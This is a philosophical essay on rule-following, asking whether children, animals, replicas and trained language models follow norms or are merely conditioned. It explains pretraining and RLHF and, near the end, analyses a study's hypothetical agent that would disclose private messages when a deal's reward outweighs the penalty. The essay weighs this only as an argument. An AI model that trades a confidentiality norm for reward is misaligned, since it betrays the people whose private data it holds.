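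Brinck (2014) makes a different complaint in *Developing an understanding of social norms and games*. The rules of a game define it, so someone who ignores them is not playing it, whereas social norms are looser and people keep renegotiating them. Brinck concludes that the experiments show little about how children learn social norms. This is a fair warning about manners and morals, but it matters less for counting by twos, which is much more like a game. Based partly on observations of children playing in ordinary surroundings, Brinck thinks that a practical feeling for norms begins in the first year, through taking part in activities with other people. Bakhurst holds a similar view.

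The experiments also test Ginsborg's view only indirectly. She says that a girl who takes "42" to be fitting need not think that a child who says "43" has made a mistake, because the other child might just be saying numbers at random. To see a mistake, the girl has to assume something more, such as that the other child is also counting by twos. The puppet in the experiments asks to join the game, so the children have a reason to assume it is trying to play the same game. If they protest because the puppet has broken a rule, they have gone beyond primitive normativity, and a younger child who didn't protest might still have primitive normativity.

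### Children and other apes

If children bring something special to their lessons, some animals given similar lessons should learn something different. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees in an African sanctuary, and children of three and four, how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator began by poking the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied this step. When it was transparent and they could see that the step was useless, they tended to leave it out. The children usually copied it in both cases.

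A pupil who dropped every step that brought no reward would never learn to say grace or begin a letter with "Dear", even though the chimpanzees look more sensible for skipping the useless step. The children seem to have taken that step as part of how one opens the box. They might instead have thought that the adult knew something they didn't, or have wanted to please her. Ben Kenward found some evidence for the first explanation in 2012, when preschool children who had copied unnecessary actions protested if a puppet skipped those actions.

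Chimpanzees react to how others treat them. Katrin Riedl and colleagues (2012) found that dominant chimpanzees retaliated against a chimpanzee that stole their food, but did not punish one that stole from a third chimpanzee. We would expect this if chimpanzees mind being robbed but have no rule against robbery.

The philosophers Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews think that such comparisons set the standard for a norm too high. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* (2022), they start from "normative regularities", patterns of conformity that a community maintains socially. Different species, and different people, might maintain these patterns by different psychological means. Suppose adult monkeys threaten any youngster that feeds out of turn, and the youngsters learn to wait as a result. This could count as a normative regularity even if no monkey ever intervened on behalf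 of another or thought about what was right.

This is a sensible way to study animals, because it lets researchers look for norms without first deciding what animals think. But it does not remove the difference between the monkey and the child. Brandom's objection to equating norms with patterns of punishment applies here too. We can describe everything the monkeys do by saying which behaviour brings threats and how the threats change it. Westra and Andrews do show that a community can maintain a pattern of behaviour that its members learned by conditioning. So growing up in such a community doesn't guarantee that a learner has been initiated into anything.

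The results count most strongly against the idea that a three-year-old is only a passive recipient of rewards. She works out a rule from very little, sometimes from a single action, and applies it to other people when she has nothing obvious to gain. The results also suggest that Sellars and Williams give adults slightly too much credit, because adults decide which rules are real but the child is already looking for rules. Ginsborg's account fits this well, since a child who readily finds one continuation more fitting than another would have something to build rules from. Luntley's fits too, although these experiments did not study attention, and a restless learner may not mind when others go wrong.

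Rödl's claim is harder to assess because two- and three-year-olds can already talk, and their families have held them to what they say for some time. A child that age could care about mistakes because she was rational from the start, or because two years of games with spoons and faces have made her care. Bakhurst's more modest view has the advantage of fitting either explanation.

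## Does it matter how a capacity was acquired?

A three-year-old who corrects a puppet may owe this ability to her nature, her upbringing or both. Its origin may make no difference to what the ability is, just as a strong man is strong whether he lifted weights or takes after his father. History might instead be evidence of a capacity without being part of it. A medical degree is a good reason to let someone set your broken leg, but a person who had learned the same skill on a battlefield would set it just as well. Or history might be part of the capacity itself, as it is part of what makes a banknote genuine. If a thief prints notes on the central bank's own press, with its paper and ink, they are counterfeit however well they match the real ones.

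If following a rule is like being strong, it doesn't matter how the capacity was acquired, and conditioning or luck could produce it. If it is like being a genuine banknote, which depends on having the right origin, then a creature with the wrong past could do everything a five-year-old does and still only act in accord with the rule without following it.

### The switch and the chart

Wittgenstein discusses the question in the *Blue Book*. In his example, a teacher repeatedly points to a yellow patch and says "yellow", then tells the pupil to take a yellow ball out of a bag, and the pupil does. Wittgenstein says we can see this teaching as a drill that caused the pupil to connect the word with yellow things, much as an electrician connects a switch to a bulb. Or we can see it as supplying a rule, such as a chart of colours and their names, which the pupil uses when he picks the ball.

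If the teaching was a drill, it was a cause of the pupil's ability, and we can describe the ability without mentioning its cause. It is then only a hypothesis that the pupil needed the drill, just as a bulb will light if the wire is in place, whoever put it there. Wittgenstein accepts that someone could conceivably understand and obey orders without ever having been taught the language, though he admits that this seems "extremely paradoxical". A blow on the head has never taught anyone English, but if one did, the person's later behaviour could be just the same as if they had been taught by a teacher.

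On the second way of looking at teaching, the pupil's present use of a rule matters rather than how he got it, although history may seem to have a larger role here. Wittgenstein imagines being asked to square 1, 2, 3 and 4 and writing 1, 4, 9 and 16. This row fits the rule for squaring, but it also fits any number of other rules, and so do the steps 1 × 1, 2 × 2 and so on. If he writes down the algebraic rule and works from it, that rule is involved in the calculation as no other rule is. Wittgenstein writes, "A rule, so far as it interests us, does not act at a distance." A pupil could work just as well from a chart he found in a drawer as from one a teacher gave him.

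Wittgenstein treats reasons in the same way. A pupil who has painted a red patch can justify his choice by comparing the patch with a sample called "red", even if he painted it automatically and never looked at the sample. If he says that someone once showed him the sample while saying "red", and that the word has brought the colour to mind ever since, he has given a cause and not a reason.

A few pages earlier, though, Wittgenstein does ask about someone's history. A water diviner says he feels in his hand that there is water three feet underground. We understand "three feet" and "I feel" separately but not together, so Wittgenstein suggests asking the man how he learned to use the words. If he had learned by digging whenever he had the feeling and measuring the depth of the water, we would not be puzzled. But Wittgenstein also accepts an answer that involves no learning: the words "three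 feet" come to the man when he feels a certain tension. So the diviner's past would be good evidence of what he means, but he could also tell us himself.

### Two minutes of England

The chart in the drawer depends on a practice, because a sheet of coloured squares with marks beside them is a chart only if people use such sheets in a certain way. Wittgenstein makes this point in Part VI of his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, where he says that to describe the phenomenon of language we have to describe a practice, not something that happens once.

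Wittgenstein imagines a god who creates a country in the middle of a wilderness. The country exists for only two minutes and exactly reproduces a part of England, including everything that goes on there. Children are in school, and one man is doing just what an English mathematician does in the middle of a calculation. Wittgenstein asks whether we should say that this two-minute man is calculating.

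He answers by asking whether we could imagine a past and a continuation of these two minutes that would make us describe them differently. We could, because a man who writes "25 × 25 = 625" may be working out the area of a field, but he may also be an actor who has memorised the marks for a play, or come from a people who decorate paper with figures. The two minutes fit all of these stories, just as the series 1, 4, 9, 16 fits many rules.

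Wittgenstein's example is a strong objection to the idea that what goes on in a man's head for two minutes settles whether he is calculating. It supports the need for a custom, which takes time, much better than it supports the need to have been taught. Wittgenstein mentions a continuation as well as a past, and people can't have learned to calculate from what happens afterwards. Suppose the god let the country go on for twenty years. Its people would do their accounts, find mistakes in them and dismiss dishonest cashiers. It would be strange to insist that none of them could add because none of them had really been to school.

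### Swampman

Donald Davidson described a more famous case in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices any difference. *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking* quotes Davidson's verdict that the replica can't recognize anything, because it "never cognized anything in the first place", and that it has no thoughts and means nothing by its sounds.

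Davidson treats a capacity's history as part of what the capacity is. He says two people can be physically alike and still think different things, just as one can be a grandfather or sunburned when the other is not. If two men have equally red skin, but the sun caused one man's redness and a chemical caused the other's, only the first is sunburned.

These comparisons help Davidson less than they seem to, because calling someone sunburned already says something about his past, and so does saying that he recognizes someone. Swampman can't recognize Davidson's friends, since he has never met them, and he can't remember Davidson's wedding, but it doesn't follow that he can't think that it is raining. Davidson has a further reason for denying that Swampman can think this: he holds that words get their meanings from the circumstances in which a speaker learned them. That is plausible for "water",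 which we learn partly through contact with water, but less plausible for "if" or "plus two".

*Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking* discusses Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig's objection that Davidson's view of Swampman conflicts with the rest of his philosophy. Davidson explains meaning by imagining a radical interpreter, who knows nothing about the speakers she meets. She works out what their sentences mean by noticing which ones they hold true in which surroundings, and by assuming that they are mostly right. She doesn't need to know how they learned to talk, so she would interpret Swampman exactly as she would have interpreted Davidson. If Davidson adds that a speaker must also have the right past, the interpreter's evidence is no longer enough to determine what anyone means.

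*Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking* objects that the story fails before the question of meaning arises. The replica matches Davidson only at an instant without duration, whereas people experience a present that lasts a little while, so a being who came into existence all at once might be "born radically insane". Swampman's first moment might be very odd, but we can suppose that he recovers and ask whether he means anything when he asks for the salt the next day.

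A better argument for making history part of the capacity starts from Brandom's objection to regularism, which showed that a person's present dispositions can't settle which of her responses are mistakes, but her past might. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a view of this kind, drawn from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. What counts as success depends on whatever helped stabilise the behaviour in the history of the organism, its lineage or the system. For example, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made an error, because frogs snap at small dark things as a result of having eaten flies.

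But a history is also a finite record. The frog's ancestors caught flies, which were also small dark moving things, and we can't tell from the record which of these the frog is looking for. This is Kripke's problem about quaddition, and it remains when we move from one person's past to a whole lineage, because the longer record is still finite. Shea's view is also milder than Davidson's. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea accepts that a new Swampman would not *immediately* have settled content, which leaves room for Swampman to acquire it from his own successes, perhaps quite soon.

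### Whose past?

Swampman has no past of his own, but he walks into a town where people have spoken English for centuries. In the two-minute country, nobody has a past, and there is no older practice for anyone to join. Because the stories remove different things, we should be careful about using one to support a conclusion about the other.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) gives a reason to care about the practice's past. It argues that a word refers to a thing because the right natural history connects the two, and that the speaker needs no particular beliefs about the thing or experience of it. A boy who has heard only that Pythagoras was "some old Greek" is still asking about Pythagoras when he asks when Pythagoras died, because he got the name from people who got it from others. If so, a speaker with no childhood could also refer to Pythagoras, provided she got the word from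 us. Swampman did not get it from us, since lightning created him and he says "Pythagoras" only by coincidence.

Go programs have acquired the same skill in two ways. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (Lyre, 2019) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo, first on a database of millions of human moves and then by having it play against itself. The next version, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned entirely from self-play. After 4.9 million games in three days, it was as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

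Whether a move in Go is legal, or whether it wins, doesn't depend on which program made it. But a program's history may help explain why it favours a certain opening, because AlphaGo, unlike AlphaGo Zero, could have picked up the habit from human players. AlphaGo Zero still depended on earlier human practice, since its designers gave it rules that people had settled long before, and those rules determined which of its games counted as wins.

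Diane Proudfoot draws a much stronger conclusion about machines in *Robots and Rule-following*. Proudfoot says that Alan Turing looked only at a machine's behaviour when he asked whether it was intelligent, while Wittgenstein also looked at its history and environment. Proudfoot argues that, if Wittgenstein is right, most and perhaps all future robots will not use language, have concepts or reason. Proudfoot takes this as an objection to the hope of building an artificial thinker, but not to useful information-processing machines.

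Wittgenstein gives good support to the claim that environment matters. He thought that people can follow a signpost only where there is a custom of doing so, and that pretending requires the right surroundings. The claim that history matters is more doubtful if it means the robot's own history. In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein says that teaching, considered as a cause of what we later do, "drops out of our considerations". The two-minute country doesn't show that individuals need a past, because it lacks a practice as well as schooldays. Even if a machine does need a past, engineers might be able to give it one. Turing suggested in 1950 that they might build something like a child's mind and then educate it.

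### Two speakers

Suppose Ruth's parents taught her to speak and her teachers taught her to count. Nora is a copy of Ruth that engineers assembled yesterday. When someone asks them to add 2 repeatedly, each writes 1002 after 1000 and can say why. If Nora's pen slips and she writes 1005, she notices and crosses it out, as Ruth would. Nora also says she learned all this from a Miss Hill at primary school, which is false.

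If history is irrelevant, both women are following the rule, and Nora is wrong only about how she acquired the ability, just as a man can speak excellent French and be wrong about where he learned it.

If the history of a capacity is evidence of its reliability, we have better grounds for trusting Ruth than Nora. Millions of people with schooling like Ruth's have been reliable, and they don't start adding 4 when they reach a million. Nora might, if the engineers connected something badly. An hour of correct answers can't rule out this error for either of them, but further tests of Nora would narrow the gap. Nora also feels sure that she can do long division, although she has never done any. Just before he describes the two-minute country, Wittgenstein asks whether we can imagine someone who knows he can calculate although he has never calculated. Nora is right that she can, but she has less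 reason to be sure of it than she thinks.

Suppose Ruth adds up a restaurant bill and gets £58, and Nora tells her it should be £68 because she forgot to carry. Ruth checks and agrees. Nora can show Ruth the column where she went wrong, and she will back down if Ruth points out that the waiter has taken off the wine. It seems Ruth would be right to thank Nora for correcting her. This counts against the view that history is part of the capacity, which implies that Nora isn't adding at all and so did not correct Ruth. On that view, she only made a noise that led Ruth to look again, as a smoke alarm might lead a cook to look in the oven.

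A defender of this view could say that Nora will soon have a past of her own, but would then have to say how soon. If it takes twenty years, the view implies that for twenty years Nora will fix errors in bills without this counting as correcting them. If a week among other people is enough, the history that matters is nothing like an upbringing.

Some things about Nora depend on her past. She didn't make the promises that Ruth made last year, and she does not remember Leeds. Promises and memories concern particular events, but adding 2 does not. The case suggests that a learner's own history is only evidence of whether she is following a rule. It doesn't suggest the same about the history of the practice, because the engineers copied a woman who could already add, and Nora has other people around her who can tell her when she is wrong.

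### What Sellars, Williams and McDowell need

Sellars's account requires some history, but not necessarily the speaker's own. Pattern-governed behaviour has to come from something that favoured the pattern. For the honeybee this was natural selection, and for Nora it could be engineers who knew how English speakers ought to respond to red things. Swampman doesn't meet this requirement, at least on his first day, because no pattern helped to produce him. Yet when Sellars explains meaning, he classifies words by their role in perceiving, inferring and acting, and Swampman's "red" has the same role as Davidson's did. Sellars could leave open whether history or role matters more, since real children have both.

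The courtesy Williams describes concerns how people treat a novice now, so it doesn't require the novice to have a past. Nora would hardly need it anyway, since she can already do what the masters do. But Williams also uses the relation between novices and masters to explain what counts as going on in the same way. This seems to commit her to saying that a practice must have had novices. It leaves open whether every participant must once have been a novice.

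McDowell comes closest to making the speaker's own history part of the capacity, since he doubts that any creature could be at home among reasons from birth, as Nora seems to have been from her first minute. But if upbringing only opens our eyes to reasons that already existed, something else might open them too. He could reply that nobody could acquire the accumulated wisdom in a language from nowhere. That would count against Swampman, but Nora's English comes from earlier generations, through Ruth. McDowell's doubt alone does not show that it had to reach her through a childhood.

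### A process or a status

Writers on Wittgenstein use "initiation" sometimes for the process of joining a practice and sometimes for the status of belonging to one, and some of their disagreements depend on which they mean. The difference is like that between naturalisation and citizenship. A woman who moves to France may become a citizen by naturalisation, while a child of French parents is a citizen from birth.

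If "initiation" names a process, Nora has not been initiated, but she may still follow rules. To show that initiation in this sense differs from conditioning, we have to find a difference in what happens during the lessons. Possible differences include a teacher taking back a mistaken nod, or a baby turning her reaching into a gesture without anyone drilling her. The process might still fail, as it does with the family dog.

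If "initiation" names a status, Nora may have it, because she can guide her actions by the standards and other people can hold her to them. Conditioning might then be one way of acquiring that status. Contrasting initiation with conditioning would be like contrasting health with medicine, since one is a result and the other may or may not produce it. Even if a child's early lessons were pure conditioning, she might be inside the practice by the age of five.

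The status also takes some time to acquire. We can hold someone to what she said only if she said it earlier and is still there to answer for it. Nora has said plenty after a day, but the two-minute man will be gone before anyone can question his sum. Other people must also be willing to hold her to what she said, and Ruth's friends might refuse once they heard about the engineers. Their refusal would not settle whether Nora belongs to the practice, as it would if the practice were a club, because she could still find the mistakes in their bills and they would have to pretend not to understand her.

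It is clearer to use "initiation" for the process and "participation" for the result. Whether a language model has been initiated then depends on what its developers did to it, and whether it participates depends on what it can do and answer for, so the two questions might have different answers.

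## Is the training of a language model conditioning?

Developers usually train a language model in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning continues this on examples or documents the developers have chosen. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The arithmetic of these stages looks a lot like the rules psychologists use to describe conditioning. But unlike a metronome or a pellet of food, much of the training text consists of people giving one another reasons.

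### Predicting the next token

Suppose a page contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". At each point on the page, the model uses the tokens so far to give a probability to every token that could come next. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25, its loss for that token is −log 0.25, or about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.69, and it reaches zero only if the model was certain of "Paris". Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the loss for a whole text, which developers then average over many texts:

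L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its probabilities. The training software calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this with more text. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion tokens this way.

A model that has had only this training continues whatever text it is given, so it may not answer a question. In one of Lambert's examples, such a model might follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", since questions like these often come in lists. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on questions paired with good answers. They use the same loss but usually compute it only on the answer's tokens, so the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. They can also fine-tune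 it on documents, such as a description of the conduct they want.

### Turning a judgment into a number

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer. A program can check a sum, but no program can simply look up whether a letter of condolence is kind. So people, or other models, compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a number. The usual formula for the probability that a judge prefers the first answer is

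P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is about 0.73. It is also 0.73 with scores of 102 and 101, because only the difference matters. Nor does a high score show that an answer is correct. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need only be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

The model then writes answers, and the software changes its weights according to a rule known as the policy gradient. In its simplest form, the change is

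Δθ ∝ (r − b) ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)

In this formula, x is the prompt (the text the model responds to), y is the model's answer and π_θ(y | x) is the probability it gave that answer. The last part of the formula is the direction in which to move the weights to make the answer more probable. The reward is r, and b is a baseline, often the average reward of recent answers. The software moves the weights in that direction if the answer's reward is above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it is below. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

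For example, suppose the model has only two possible answers and one number for each. Both numbers start at 0, so each answer has a probability of 0.5. The model gives the first answer and gets a reward of 1. With a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 1, the number for the first answer rises by (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the number for the second falls by 0.25. The probability of the first answer becomes e^0.25 / (e^0.25 + e^−0.25), or about 0.62. If the model gives the same answer again and gets the same reward, with the baseline unchanged, the probability rises to about 0.71.

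### The honeybee's rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for classical conditioning that *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* calls the cornerstone of modern theory in the field, despite some crucial shortcomings. *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* gives a simple version:

new v = v + α(λ − v)

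Suppose a honeybee smells an odour just before it gets sugar water. The strength of the association between them is v, which we can treat as the probability that the bee responds to the odour alone. The learning rate is α, and λ is the greatest strength that the sugar water can support. If α is 0.3 and λ is 1, three pairings raise v from 0 to 0.3, then to 0.51 and then to 0.657. Each increase is smaller than the last because v is closer to λ.

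Pretraining follows almost the same rule. In a toy model with one number for each possible next token, each step to reduce the loss raises the number for the token that came next by the step size times (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. This has the same form as α(λ − v) with a ceiling of 1, because both rules reduce the error in a prediction. *Synchrony can destabilize reward-sensitive networks* explains that the Rescorla–Wagner rule can be read as gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks by reducing error in small steps. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* describes the Rescorla–Wagner rule as a close relative of the delta rule, an early method of training artificial networks.

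The rule also explains an effect called blocking. If an animal has already learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then sounds a tone along with the light before the food, the animal learns little about the tone. The animal already expected the food, so there was almost no error to learn from. Likewise, a token that a model already predicts with near certainty hardly changes the model's weights.

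Reinforcement learning is closer to operant conditioning. Before Skinner's work, Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, which is that an animal tends to repeat acts with satisfying consequences. Lambert traces the word "reward" to this research. The policy gradient is a more exact version of the same idea, and it also depends on surprise. If every answer gets a reward of 1, the baseline rises to 1 and learning stops.

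We can describe all of these stages without calling any response correct, just as we can with the training of Skinner's rat, so by that standard they are conditioning. The "error" in the formulas is only the gap between what the model predicted and what came next. Even when a program rewards correct sums, we can describe it as giving a 1 whenever the model's answer matches a stored string of digits. The designers stored "12" because 7 and 5 make 12, but if someone had stored "13" by mistake, training with the same rule would have led the model to write "13".

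This would not much trouble Sellars, who thought the right sort of conditioning could produce a thinker. The comparison with conditioning also leaves a good deal out. The bee in this simple version of the rule has one association, and the toy model has two numbers. A real model's probabilities all depend on the same enormous set of weights, so training on one sentence can change how it responds to thousands of others, and a single response may be a page of argument. If we know that an update follows a rule for conditioning, we know how the weights change, but very little about what the model can do afterwards.

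### What a score leaves out

A user asks a model to write a false job reference. The model politely declines and offers to help with an honest one, and a judge gives the answer a score of 1. The judge may have liked its honesty, politeness or brevity, but the score is the same in each case, and the training update makes the whole answer more probable.

More examples can narrow this down. If rude refusals to lie also score well, and polite lies score badly, honesty will matter more than politeness. But the scores still won't convey that an employer might rely on the reference and hire someone dangerous. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, compare scores with a parent saying "that was rude" and point out that a score of 0.6 conveys almost nothing about why a performance fell short or how to improve it.

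A mother's smile doesn't contain a reason either, but she can take it back, just as the teacher who nodded at the wrong row of dots can take back the nod. An annotator who marks the wrong answer as better can correct the record, and the developers can retrain the model, but the new update only pushes the weights the other way. The model gets no indication that the earlier score was a mistake.

Training on people's preferences can also make a model behave more like people, including when they are wrong. Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 sentences to complete, such as "The dog who ate the cakes is/are". People tend to make mistakes here because the plural "cakes" is next to the verb. The successes and failures of the version without human feedback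 did not correlate with people's (−0.04). The version with human feedback was more like people and reproduced some of their typical errors. The two versions may have differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive, but we would expect this result if a reward stands for approval, which can differ from correctness.

Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues see human feedback as an idealized form of the feedback that children get in conversation. When a father doesn't understand his daughter, he asks "What?", and she learns that something she said wasn't quite right. The analogy is helpful only up to a point, because the father's question is also part of their conversation, and she has to answer it. An annotator who ranks two answers judges the model's words without addressing the model.

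### Reading other people's corrections

Pretraining data contains plenty of the explanation that the scores leave out. People write "No, it's 12, you forgot to carry", and they explain in reviews why a novel is dull. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares training data to legal precedent, the past decisions that judges rely on. Judges give reasons for their decisions, and later judges can use those reasons. Much of the writing in a model's training data similarly records both what people concluded and why.

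Pretraining mostly pairs what somebody said with what somebody said next, rather than words with things. To predict the words after "You can't conclude that, because", a model has to pick up something about which conclusions don't follow. Brandom says that understanding a concept means being able to tell what follows from applying it, and text shows people doing this constantly. A parrot that heard "red" only when a trainer held up something red would have no such examples to learn from.

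But the corrections in this text are addressed to other people. Suppose a pupil posts "7 + 5 = 13" on a homework forum and somebody replies that it is 12. A parent would encourage a child to give only the second answer. Pretraining makes both more probable, because its standard is what people wrote, including their mistakes. If nine pages in ten continue "7 + 5 =" with 12 and the tenth with 13, and nothing else distinguishes them, the loss is lowest when the model gives 12 a probability of 0.9 and 13 a probability of 0.1. A child who answered 13 one time in ten would still need correcting.

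Usually something else distinguishes the pages. The tenth page may be full of other mistakes, or have a teacher's comments at the bottom. A model that predicts text well has to use such signs, and to predict the teacher's comments it must register that 13 was the wrong answer. So training that treats truth and error alike can still reward sensitivity to the difference. The pupil's mistake is still not a lesson for the model, but the model could learn a lot from the many lessons to other people that appear in its training text.

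### Criticism in words

Developers can also criticize a model's answers in words. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of doing this, and arranges those that change the model's weights by how much of the criticism's wording they preserve.

Some methods train the model on the criticism as well as the improved answer. Suppose a model writes an email turning down a wedding invitation, and a critic replies that it sounds cold and should mention how much the couple's friendship means. Developers can train the model on the request, the criticism and an improved email together, so that it learns how the criticism leads to the improvement. Some earlier studies left out the criticism and trained on the improved version alone. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained with the criticism included may learn to follow any criticism, even when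 it is wrong.

Other methods use words only to decide what to keep. In one, the model writes many answers, a judge checks them against a written principle, and developers fine-tune the model on those that pass. This gives the model good examples but no explanation of why the other answers failed. Even less of the verbal content remains when annotators score each step of a solution and discard their comments, though the scores still show where the solution went wrong. Scoring each step works substantially better than scoring only the final result. The least remains when a judge says that one answer is better than another "because it addresses the edge case" (an unusual situation that the other answer overlooked), and the developers record only which answer the judge preferred.

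Sun and colleagues used both written criticism and scores to train a model to imitate people, such as a student who makes mistakes or a person who wants to keep a secret. The model first gives an ordinary answer. Another model scores it and writes a criticism, and the first model tries again with the criticism added to its prompt. Both attempts get scores, and the software then makes the better ones more probable as answers to the original prompt alone. After training, the model can give the better sort of answer without the criticism.

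On ten tests, the resulting model averaged 0.726, compared with 0.678 for the same model with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.533 before either kind of training. It did slightly worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on two of the tests. The criticism seems to have helped overall, but it did so by changing what the model wrote on its second attempt. The update still strengthened answers with high scores. If a bad criticism had happened to produce a better answer, the software would have reinforced that answer just as strongly.

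The method also depends on what the model can already do. A score of 0.6 can change any model's weights, but a criticism in Finnish is no use to a model that has never read Finnish. Wittgenstein said that explanation needs a listener who already has some language. The order of training fits this, since developers can correct a model in words only after pretraining has made it respond to words in roughly the right way.

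### Norms and prices

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that a reward cannot teach someone to leave a reason out of account, however many scores it uses. A driver who is late may decide that a speeding fine is worth paying. But a person who takes the rule against fraud seriously doesn't weigh the money she could make against the badness of fraud, because she doesn't treat the money as a reason to commit fraud at all. Baum and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that some reasons are exclusionary, that is, reasons not to act on certain other reasons. For example, if a pupil's father offers to mend the teacher's roof, she should ignore the offer when she marks the boy's work, rather than treat it as a weak reason for a better mark that his bad spelling outweighs.

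In the main example, an agent (a model that carries out tasks) negotiates a deal by email and must not disclose what is in private messages. Suppose it can close the deal only by disclosing a message, and that closing the deal earns a reward of 10 while disclosing the message brings a penalty of 15. The agent does better by keeping quiet, but if the deal earns 20, it does better by disclosing. Raising the penalty to 1,000 only means that the deal must earn more before disclosing is better. Baum and colleagues say that a reward can represent how much a consideration counts, but not that one consideration overrides another, or that some gains don't count.

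An infinite penalty for disclosure wouldn't solve the problem, because the norm rules out the deal as a reason to disclose a private message but doesn't ban disclosure absolutely. If a message reveals a threat to somebody's life, the agent may be right to forward it. Developers could use two separate rewards and always rank the norm above the task. Baum and colleagues accept that this would stop a large deal from outweighing the norm, but they object that it fixes in advance which consideration takes priority in every context.

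They also complain that a reward loses the generality of a norm. The norm forbids disclosure in any form, including forms no one has thought of, while each score applies only to a particular episode. This is true, but it applies to any teaching by examples, so it is less distinctive than the point about exclusion. A teacher who corrects "1004" is also responding to one answer, and Wittgenstein's pupil shows how little one correction does to settle which rule to follow.

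Baum and colleagues are right that when gains and penalties are added into a single total, every gain counts. It is harder to draw a conclusion about the agent from this. They say their claim concerns what the training objective encodes and selects for, and allow that something like a real constraint might emerge inside the network. Yet they also conclude that training instils norms in a policy, the agent's way of choosing what to do, "only as prices". To reach that conclusion, they assume the agent chooses by weighing gains against penalties.

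The policy gradient doesn't require an agent like that. In the case with two answers, the update raised one answer's probability from 0.50 to about 0.62 without the model having to estimate or compare rewards. If disclosure always loses more reward than it gains during training, an agent that works this out each time will do well, and so will an agent that never thinks of disclosing. They would behave differently when a much larger deal came along, but the scores so far don't favour either of them. Baum and colleagues could fairly reply that the training therefore did not teach the norm, even if the agent ended up with something like it, but this is a weaker claim than that the agent would break the norm for a large enough reward.

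The same argument would apply to children if they learned only from rewards. If a mother smiles when her daughter keeps a secret and frowns when she tells one, we could add up those smiles and frowns in a single total too. Yet we don't conclude that the girl will betray her friends for a large enough smile. Perhaps this is because her mother also explains what a secret is, and tells her that wanting to impress people is no excuse for telling one.

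Developers can put explanations of that kind into a model's training. Baum and colleagues exempt fine-tuning on examples and on documents that explain norms from their claim about prices, because it attaches no penalty to violations. Pretraining uses the same loss, so it should be exempt too. They are less impressed by a written rule that a model has in view while rewards shape what it does with the rule, because a model can have a rule in view without being governed by it. Their argument therefore applies only to learning from reward, and a model can also be trained in other ways.

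Unlike a reward, a document can state, for example, that the size of a deal is never a reason to disclose a private message. Fine-tuning a model on the document makes it more likely to produce that sentence, and perhaps to act on it. But the loss measures only how well the model predicts the sentence, and a model could predict it well without acting on it, just as a witness can recite the oath perfectly while working out whether lying would benefit them.

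## Has a trained language model entered the practice?

In an example from Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?*, a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney". The user says that it is Canberra, and the chatbot apologises and gets the name right for the rest of the conversation. If the user asks in a new conversation, it may say "Sydney" again. The best models now name capitals correctly, but the same thing can happen with harder questions.

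Even if a language model's training was conditioning, the model might still participate in the practice, for example by making a claim and then taking it back, because how someone acquired an ability doesn't settle what she can do with it. Philosophers who deny that the model participates give different reasons. Some say that it responds to the wrong kind of norm. Others say that it has nothing at stake, that it can't answer for what it says, or that it doesn't share our form of life. Someone could accept any one of these reasons and reject the rest.

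### Probable words and good inferences

The article *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that language models remain outside the practices in which people hold one another to what they say. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends and extends this view. Both start from Brandom's account of commitment and entitlement. A child learns to speak among people who treat what she says as right or wrong and expect her to answer for it, whereas a model, on this view, learns which words tend to follow which. Sambrotta says we initiate the child into a practice but only calibrate the model to reproduce regularities. Better calibration would not amount to initiation, just as making a clock more accurate does not bring it closer to knowing the time.

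The argument relies on Brandom's objection to regularism, which shows that being correct is different from being usual. But it doesn't follow that a system built by tracking what is usual can respond only to what is usual. The standard that shaped an ability can differ from the standard the ability lets someone meet. For example, natural selection favoured ancestors of ours who left more descendants, but a woman adding up a bill is trying to get the right total.

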